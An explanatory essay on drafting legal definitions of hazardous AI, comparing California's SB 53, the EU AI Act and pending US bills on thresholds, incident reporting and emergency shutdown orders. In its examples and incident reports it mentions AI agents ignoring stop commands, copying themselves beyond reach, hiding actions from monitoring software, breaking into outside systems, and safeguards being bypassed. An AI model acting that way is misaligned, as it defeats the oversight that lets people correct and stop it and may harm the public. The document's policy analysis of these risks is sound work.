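# Defining hazardous AI systems in law: dangerousness and loss of control as separate conditions

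## What a legal definition of a hazardous AI system has to do

A legal definition of a hazardous AI system is the passage in a statute, regulation or treaty that specifies which AI systems, or events involving them, are harmful enough to restrict, report or stop. The European Union and several American states have enacted such definitions since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed others. The definitions draw on two ideas, dangerousness and control. Dangerousness is how much harm a system could do, or help somebody do, regardless of who directs it. Control is the ability of identified people to direct, correct and stop a system in time to matter, and loss of control is the failure of that ability. A system can be very dangerous while its operators fully control it, or escape their control without being able to hurt anyone. Many laws still mix the two ideas, sometimes within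 a single sentence.

### Why a law needs a definition

According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, statutory definitions determine how far a law reaches and what its enforcing agency may do. Courts in many jurisdictions also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, according to the review, and this may not be what specialists mean. "Loss of control" could easily be read differently by the two groups. A safety researcher may use it to mean a permanent escape from all human authority, while a judge may think of a driver losing control of a car.

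An episode in June 2026 shows what can happen without a legal definition. The US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after officials concluded that the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complained that the government had to improvise with a trade instrument, with no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. Lieu was promoting his own bill, but his practical complaint is still valid, because a company cannot check its model in advance against a standard that does not exist.

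### Coverage thresholds and triggers

Most of these laws contain both a size test and a definition of the hazard, and the two are easy to confuse. The size test is a coverage threshold, which determines who is subject to the law. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), enacted in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither number describes a hazard, since a model can exceed 10^26 operations and never harm anyone.

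A trigger is a fact that, once established, brings a legal consequence into force. In SB 53, one trigger is a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The developer has 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Other duties in the law depend on "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property loss caused in one of the ways the law lists.

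The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, separates the two more openly. It lists the compute, revenue and spending figures under the heading "coverage thresholds" and defines catastrophic risk separately. Its "large" tier begins at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, and its "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer must meet both figures to enter a tier, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue stays out of the upper tiers however capable its models are. The size test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also pending, requires computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud market rates and a company that earns at least $500 million a year from the technology.

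The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses training compute both as a size test and as evidence of danger. Under Article 51, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" counts as a model "with systemic risk", and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

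### Why training compute is a rough stand-in for danger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up, lists the advantages of compute as a yardstick: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. An estimate made before the model is built gives earlier warning than any test of the finished model.

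One weakness of a fixed compute threshold as a measure of danger is that it catches more models as the industry grows. Training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, assumed that the strictest duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies. They warned on publication that hundreds of models might pass the European threshold of 10^25 within a few years. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and found no commitment from the Commission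 to update the threshold.

Some dangerous models also fall below this threshold, because more efficient training produces equal ability from fewer operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below California's threshold. US government testers had found those models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones. This is a weakness in control, which a count of training operations does not measure.

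The thresholds also leave out what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none covers inference, the computing a model uses while it runs. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists ways for a developer to reach frontier ability while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or giving it unusually large amounts of computing when it runs. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking them in any jurisdiction it examined.

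In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as ordinary machines exceeded it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the case to illustrate "governance misspecification", in which a law relies on a proxy that gradually stops matching what legislators cared about.

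There is little dispute about the remedy. Both *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and *Beyond Training* accept compute as an easily applied first filter but not as the only test. Legislators have added ways to revise the compute thresholds, but these have gaps. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first review due by January 2027, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though one factor the official would weigh, progress in algorithmic efficiency, makes smaller training runs more dangerous. If a model trained with 10^25 operations became capable of mass harm, it would stay outside the Act until Congress amended the Act. The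 California legislature did acknowledge the problem, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Hazard, risk and the sources of each

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A tank of chlorine behind a swimming pool is a hazard, and the risk depends on the state of the valve, the lock on the door and the number of people downwind. The difference matters in drafting because a law about hazards can apply to a system based on what it could do, while a law about risks requires somebody to estimate how likely the harm is in the system's actual use.

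Three further terms describe where the harm comes from:

- A *capability* is something a system is able to do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web server.
- A *propensity* is something it tends to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present false statements as fact.
- An *affordance* is a tool, permission or connection through which it can act on the world, such as a login to a company's payment system.

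The EU *Safety & Security Chapter* lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities, and a combined thirteen affordances and circumstances as sources of systemic risk. Affordances are awkward for a drafter because they can change the hazard while the model stays the same. For example, a customer can give a model a payment login in a minute, with no retraining. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

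Dangerousness and loss of control are separate questions, but they have many causes in common, so a definition can't simply pair capability with dangerousness and propensity with loss of control. An AI system that is very good at breaking into computers, for example, can do more damage and is also harder to shut down. The European list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and self-replication alongside weapons knowledge, and the European list of affordances includes the level of human oversight. Bengio and colleagues hold that a severe loss of control would need sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity.

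Some dangerous abilities, such as expert knowledge of toxins, do not help a system resist its operators. The overlap between dangerousness and loss of control is still a fair argument for merging the two conditions, since one test would be enough if the most dangerous systems were always the hardest to control.

### The four combinations

If each condition is either met or not, systems fall into four groups. Real systems meet the conditions to varying degrees, but this simple version is enough to show the gaps.

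| Dangerous? | Under control? | Example | Definition based on harm alone | Definition based on control alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An obedient model that helps its user make a chemical weapon | Catches it | Misses it |
| Yes | No | An agent able to disable a power grid that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach | Catches it | Catches it |
| Hardly | No | A weak agent that ignores a stop command while it renames files on an isolated computer | Misses it | Catches it |
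| No | Yes | A translation tool that stops when its user closes the window | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

People usually picture the runaway agent in the second row, which satisfies both definitions. If they start from that case, they can debate for a long time before noticing that the definitions differ.

A model can be dangerous even when it follows its user's instructions and its developer could cut off access at any moment. A law that applied only when people could no longer direct or stop a system would exclude every system that is dangerous because it follows instructions. California's drafters avoided this gap by listing expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a route to catastrophic risk, separate from evading control.

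The outcomes are reversed for the weak agent. Under SB 53, even the evasion route counts only where it could contribute to harm on a catastrophic scale, which misnamed files would not cause. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction would be a "covered incident" even if it caused no harm, provided it happened outside structured testing and the system and its operator were large enough to fall under the bill.

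People disagree about whether a law should cover the weak agent. One view is that it should not, because public authorities have limited attention and a harmless failure is an ordinary software fault for the developer to fix. The opposing view is that the failure is an early warning, because the same training methods may later produce a stronger model with the same fault. The answer depends on whether control failures in weak systems predict failures in strong ones. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that there was still too little evidence to say whether or how current capabilities and propensities would scale into loss of control. That uncertainty is a better reason to ask developers to report such failures than to ban the systems. The agent's affordances also matter, because it is nearly harmless on its isolated computer but may not be once somebody connects it to a bank.

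Even when a definition based on harm alone covers the right systems, it also puts a model that its developer controls in the same class as a runaway agent, although they call for different responses. Ordering the developer to switch the system off works for the controlled model, but may have no effect on the runaway agent because the developer has lost the ability to carry out the order.

### How the question reached legislatures

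The EU legislated first, with an Act based on a model's capability and a presumption tied to compute. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a full shutdown capability into covered models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped that requirement and relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws.

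Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident made the bills more urgent, but it does not explain everything in them, since IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was already describing a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June. Proposals that followed in September took different approaches. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban "superintelligence", which they define mainly by a system's capabilities. It also describes a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would develop ways to discover and control AI agents. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September.

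### The drafter's tasks

The drafter of such a definition does best to start by settling what the definition triggers, who decides whether its terms are met, and what proof is required. A duty to file a report can be worded more loosely than a power to shut down a company's product. Next comes the dangerousness condition, which specifies how much harm is required and how it may come about. The drafter then has to provide for systems that are hazardous while fully under control, since remedies designed for runaway systems will not apply to them. The loss-of-control condition has to specify who must lose control, for how long, and with what result.

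The drafter has to write down both conditions before deciding whether to join them with "and" or "or", a choice that can add whole rows of the table above to the definition or remove them. Each condition then needs a test that a regulator can run. Tests for dangerousness estimate what a system could do, and tests for controllability estimate how far people can direct and stop the system as it is built and run. Finally, the drafter has to try the finished wording on actual cases, including the incidents of 2026.

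## Choosing what the definition triggers, who decides and on what proof

The legal consequence comes first because it determines how broad the definition can safely be. Laws and bills on advanced AI use five main consequences: a duty to assess a system, a duty to report an event, an emergency order, a ban, and liability after harm. They differ in how serious it is if the law applies to a harmless system (a false alarm) or fails to apply to a hazardous one (a miss), and in how much anyone can prove at the time of the decision.

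### Duties to assess and to report

The lightest consequence is a duty to assess. The FRONTIER Act would make a large developer check whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. A significant change in deployment, such as releasing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), could require a fresh assessment. A false alarm means paying to test a harmless model, while a miss leaves a dangerous one untested. Nobody can realistically prove danger before the assessment produces the evidence, so requiring that proof first would be circular. A coverage threshold is therefore a good enough trigger here, although it is a flawed measure of hazard.

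Mandatory testing is also the least controversial consequence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme.

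A duty to report requires slightly more proof, because an incident must have occurred. A false alarm creates some paperwork and takes up an official's time, and confidential filing keeps the damage to the company's reputation small. If an incident goes unreported, the government doesn't learn of a fault that other developers' systems may share. Reasonable belief is the realistic standard, because a company rarely knows the full cause of an incident in its first few days.

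| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | In force | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
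| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | 15 days |

New York's deadline, which The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), is a fifth as long as California's. The European code's deadline depends on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, but that together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court ruling.

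The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as the period's length. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the developer can amend its report later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the 15 days begin when the company "becomes aware" of an incident. A cautious lawyer could read that wording as allowing the company to finish its internal investigation before the 15 days begin.

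### Emergency orders, bans and liability

Mistakes do much more harm in an emergency order, as the Commerce Department's export control directive of June 2026 showed. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*, the department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lawfare called the practical effect a global kill switch. Access to Fable 5 returned 19 days later.

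It is still unclear whether this was a false alarm. Officials acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The published legal grounds do not settle the matter. Mayer Brown (2026) lists two: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an "unacceptable risk" that the technology would reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Neither describes a model that any criminal could use for hacking. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

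A mistaken order can discourage companies from cooperating with government testing, as well as reduce their sales. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a cyber law expert says a company has little reason to cooperate if it thinks the tests are inaccurate and the government acts on them anyway. But failing to act against a dangerous system could lead to many deaths, which no later order would undo. The official deciding will usually have partial test results, an evaluator's warning or some intelligence, gathered over a few days. Such evidence can meet a standard of about reasonable belief at most, so the order needs an early expiry date to make up for the weak proof.

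With a ban, the legislature judges a whole class of systems in advance. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to prohibit superintelligence would carry a 20-year prison term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. If the definition covers a harmless technology, society loses its benefits until the legislature changes the law, and if it misses a dangerous one, a developer can lawfully build what the ban was meant to prevent. Prosecutors would have to prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to follow. For both reasons, a ban works better when it is based on a precursor capability, meaning a measurable ability that comes before the feared harm, than on a forecast of the harm itself.

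Liability decisions can draw on the best evidence, because the harm has already happened and a court has months or years to study it. In an ordinary civil case, the victim has to show that the system more likely than not caused the injury. A false alarm makes a company pay for damage it did not cause, while a miss leaves victims without compensation and weakens the incentive for care. Liability also has the least need for a special definition of hazard, since courts already know how to assess fault and causation. Its weaknesses are that it usually applies only after the harm and that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Lawsuits can also seek to prevent harm, as when eight states suing OpenAI asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

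### Three procedures for an emergency order

Three American proposals, none of them law, would replace the improvisation of June with a defined procedure. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is before the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass by then. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of a revised version on November 19, but a week later there was still no bill text. The third proposal, the AEGIS Act, is a private draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, as Baker Botts'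 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

The Senate has not got as far. In late September it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats will control the next Congress, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. For now there is a voluntary accord, signed by six company heads and President Trump in September, that provides for internal and external safety auditors, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

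| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must exist first | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | A foreseeable and imminent danger of catastrophic harm |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
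| When a court comes in | After a final order | After the order, if the company asks | Before any suspension |
| When the order expires | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) | The bill sets no date | The published accounts give no date |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the process goes as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk is too close for that.
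2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and can cover development and internal use as well as public release.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction going, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and the reasons.
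5. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding, based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary must provide the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only a burden of justifying the order. Federal procurement rules use the same words for suspending a contractor, where they mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard is low but sensible for a 45-day order.

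Court review is the weaker part of the design. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, and no court can review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until a final order exists. If the Secretary lets a provisional order run for 45 days and then drops the matter, the developer may never get a judge to review it, except on a constitutional claim. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts.

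The AI Kill Switch Act is faster and much less detailed. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the company must take whatever "proportionate" action the Secretary orders, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not set a standard of proof or say who bears the burden. It also has no rule for lifting an order once the danger has passed, which is a serious gap because penalties can reach $20 million a day.

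Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model on its own authority, even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relied on Politico's copy of the text. The department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, and no other agency could halt the model instead.

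Two examples show which of these powers the government could use before harm occurs. Suppose an evaluator finds that a public model will guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards fail. Commerce could issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act within hours. Under the AEGIS draft it could go to court, though the judge might ask whether harm is imminent when no user has yet tried to make the pathogen. Homeland Security could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act, because no covered incident has occurred.

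If an agent hid its actions from its operator's monitoring software during ordinary work but hurt nobody, Homeland Security could act at once, because the Kill Switch Act treats concealment as a covered incident with or without harm. The other two proposals would let Commerce act only if it could connect the episode to an impending catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act therefore allows action before harm when the warning is a failure of control, but not when the warning is a dangerous capability.

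The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act is also a weaker limit than its drafters probably intended. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, not the harm itself. A model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing mass casualties in five years arguably presents that risk today. A court might well read the provision more narrowly, but a drafter who wants to cover only near-term harm should say that the harm, not the risk, must be impending.

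Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a comparable power to restrict a model's access to the market (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article requires neither a past incident nor an imminent harm, so the Commission can act earlier than any of the American proposals would allow. But it works through requests, which the Commission can choose to precede with a "structured dialogue" with the company, so it suits a slow problem better than an emergency.

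### The evaluator's duty to refer a risk

An emergency power is of little use if officials don't learn of the danger. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. Both the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft rely on outside evaluators to report danger, and give them 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk.

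In the FRONTIER Act this duty falls on the "independent verification organizations" that Commerce would license and that only the very largest developers would have to hire. The 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, so a worried evaluator could run another month of tests before they begin. Requiring evaluators to refer any reasonable suspicion would alert officials sooner but cause more false alarms.

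The bill's immunity clause may make evaluators more hesitant to report problems. It protects them from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe, unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It does not clearly protect them from a developer that sues over a false alarm, because no catastrophe has occurred. An evaluator would therefore be safer from lawsuits if it stayed silent. The threat of losing their licence does give evaluators a reason to report. Commerce must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator can show that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes. Adding a sentence that protects referrals made in good faith would be a simple remedy.

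The AEGIS draft has a weaker version of this arrangement. Its evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic has since said it is looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

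### How narrow the emergency power should be

Politico's publication of the AEGIS draft in October set off an argument about how hard it should be for the government to stop a model. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the early reactions, most of them hostile. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode gave the most detailed objections. By Calvin's account, to justify an order the agency head would have to show imminent danger and also show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would not defer to the agency head's judgment about alternatives. Calvin says the court would have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He also thinks the draft would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous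 model, which some of them may be able to do now.

The draft is narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a framework under which governments could block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. During the Senate talks, Anthropic also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl report.

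The main argument for a narrow power is distrust of whoever holds it. Bullock, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, concedes that an emergency shutdown is among the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a disfavoured company. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse. In March the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the June directive followed. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down, so its fears are weak evidence of where the threshold should be.

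Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court route in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared it to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government has to take a model down first and argue about it later.

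The workplace comparison supports both sides. Under American occupational safety law, the Labor Department has to go to court to stop an imminent danger, but a judge can grant a short temporary order before hearing from the employer, so going to court doesn't have to be slow. The main problem with the AEGIS draft is how much Commerce would have to prove, especially that nothing else would work. That is nearly impossible to show in a few days about a system that nobody fully understands.

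Some critics find even the FRONTIER Act too narrow. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would make the first decision on whether to release a risky model, weighing its benefits against its dangers themselves. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees an advantage in the government stepping in only for an imminent catastrophe and otherwise leaving technical judgments to licensed specialists. His defence holds only if the specialists are good and Commerce hears from them in time.

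A drafter can decide who acts first separately from how much they must prove, although the dispute treats these as one choice. Commerce could act first on modest evidence, as in the FRONTIER Act, and then have to persuade a judge within a week or two. This would guard against a hostile official better than 45 days without ordinary court review, and it would stop a dangerous model sooner than the AEGIS draft would.

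### One definition for every consequence

A common drafting mistake is to write a single definition and attach every consequence to it. The AI Kill Switch Act does this with "covered incident", which triggers both the 15-day report and the power to order a shutdown. The definition includes harmless acts of concealment, which makes it suitably wide for reporting but far too wide for a shutdown, where only the requirement of proportionate action restrains the Secretary. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, has also introduced a U.S. House bill on reports to Commerce, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Treating reporting separately makes it easier to give each duty its own trigger.

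The AEGIS draft errs in the other direction. Cimino said that its risk threshold came straight from California law. But in SB 53 that threshold mostly determines which dangers a company has to plan for and disclose, so a high figure only limits paperwork. In the AEGIS draft, the same figure limits the government's power to stop a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds high casualty or damage thresholds in all the current US bills, so other drafters could easily make the same mistake. Mowshowitz complained that this summer's break-in at Hugging Face would not have triggered anything at such a threshold. That seems too strong, at least on reporting, because Cimino says the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

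The FRONTIER Act handles this best, with one term for the risks that developers must assess, another for the incidents they must report and a third for the dangers that justify an order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm at all, while the power to act is reserved for large events. Separate terms do make a statute longer and give lawyers more to argue about. A drafter can limit this by describing the hazard once and changing only the timing and the proof. For a model that helps people make biological weapons, the five triggers might be:

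- *Assessment:* the model is above the coverage threshold.
- *Report:* the developer reasonably believes that the model has given a user such help.
- *Emergency order:* adequate evidence shows that somebody is likely to get such help before the developer can repair the safeguards.
- *Ban:* the model reaches a stated score on a test named in the law, and the developer knows it.
- *Liability:* the model's help more likely than not contributed to the injury.

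## Writing the dangerousness condition

The dangerousness condition in a law sets how much harm a system has to be capable of, which harms count, and how closely the system must be connected with them. California's SB 53 is the best text to take apart, because it is in force and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act copied most of its wording. In the codified version that CounselStack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two results. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

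- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

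*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that some of this wording came from negotiations with the bill's opponents. The legislature merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk". It also added exclusions and limited some reportable incidents to those that actually hurt someone.

### The amount of harm

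The AI Kill Switch Act has much lower figures. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, one kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in "economic damages". Neither that bill nor the FRONTIER Act, which keeps California's figures, explains its numbers. As a rough check, dividing the money by the casualties gives $20 million per casualty for California's figures and $10 million per death for the Kill Switch Act's. US agencies use a value of roughly $13 million per life when weighing safety rules, so both ratios are at least within a normal range.

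The figures are hard to compare because SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while the Kill Switch Act counts only deaths. The committee's synopsis of SB 53 omits the injuries and shortens the threshold to "more than 50 deaths". A chemical release that killed 9 people and left 400 with permanent lung damage would exceed SB 53's threshold, but it would miss the Kill Switch Act's unless the economic damages reached $100 million. A drafter who wants a low threshold should therefore include injuries and define which injuries count. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so a court would have to decide whether it includes, for example, severe psychiatric harm.

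### The kind of harm

Financial losses raise a similar problem. Under SB 53, a financial loss counts only if it is damage to property or loss of property, tangible or intangible. A cyberattack that closed several ports for a week could cost businesses billions in missed sales while destroying almost nothing. Those missed sales are probably "economic damages" under the Kill Switch Act, but they are not obviously property under SB 53.

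California also excludes falls in share prices, as does the FRONTIER Act. Without this exclusion, a cyberattack that cut the share price of a $100 billion company by 1% would reach the $1 billion threshold. The Kill Switch Act has no such exclusion, so a 0.1% fall in the same company's share price might be enough to meet its threshold.

All three American texts leave out harms that involve neither casualties nor financial loss, so using an AI system to take over a government without bloodshed might not meet any of their thresholds. The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" is wider and sets no numerical threshold. It covers reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided that the risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The advantage is that a bloodless coup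 or mass surveillance could qualify, but a company cannot work out in advance where the line is, and officials get a lot of discretion. This is tolerable when officials start with a request or a dialogue with the company, as they do in the EU, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal law.

California's list of routes narrows the kinds of harm further and leaves some odd gaps. It includes murder but not manslaughter. Murder in California requires malice, and it is unclear how a court would find malice in a model. Suppose an unsupervised agent that manages drug deliveries carelessly reroutes a shipment of insulin and 60 patients die. A human who did this might be guilty of manslaughter at most, so the deaths would not be covered. The list also omits arson and vandalism, even though property damage is half of the threshold. A closed list tells developers what to test for, and adding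 reckless killing and the destruction of property would keep that benefit.

### One large harm and many small ones

Two invented cases show how the thresholds work. In the first, an agent breaks into the control system of a chemical plant and causes an explosion that kills 40 people and destroys $700 million of property. Nobody else is seriously hurt. In the second, an agent attacks 300 hospitals over a year. Each attack causes one death and $4 million of damage, for a total of 300 deaths and $1.2 billion. In both cases the agent acts without human oversight and nobody intended what it did.

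| Threshold | One explosion (40 deaths, $700 million) | 300 attacks (300 deaths, $1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | Below both figures | Above both, but only if the attacks are a single incident |
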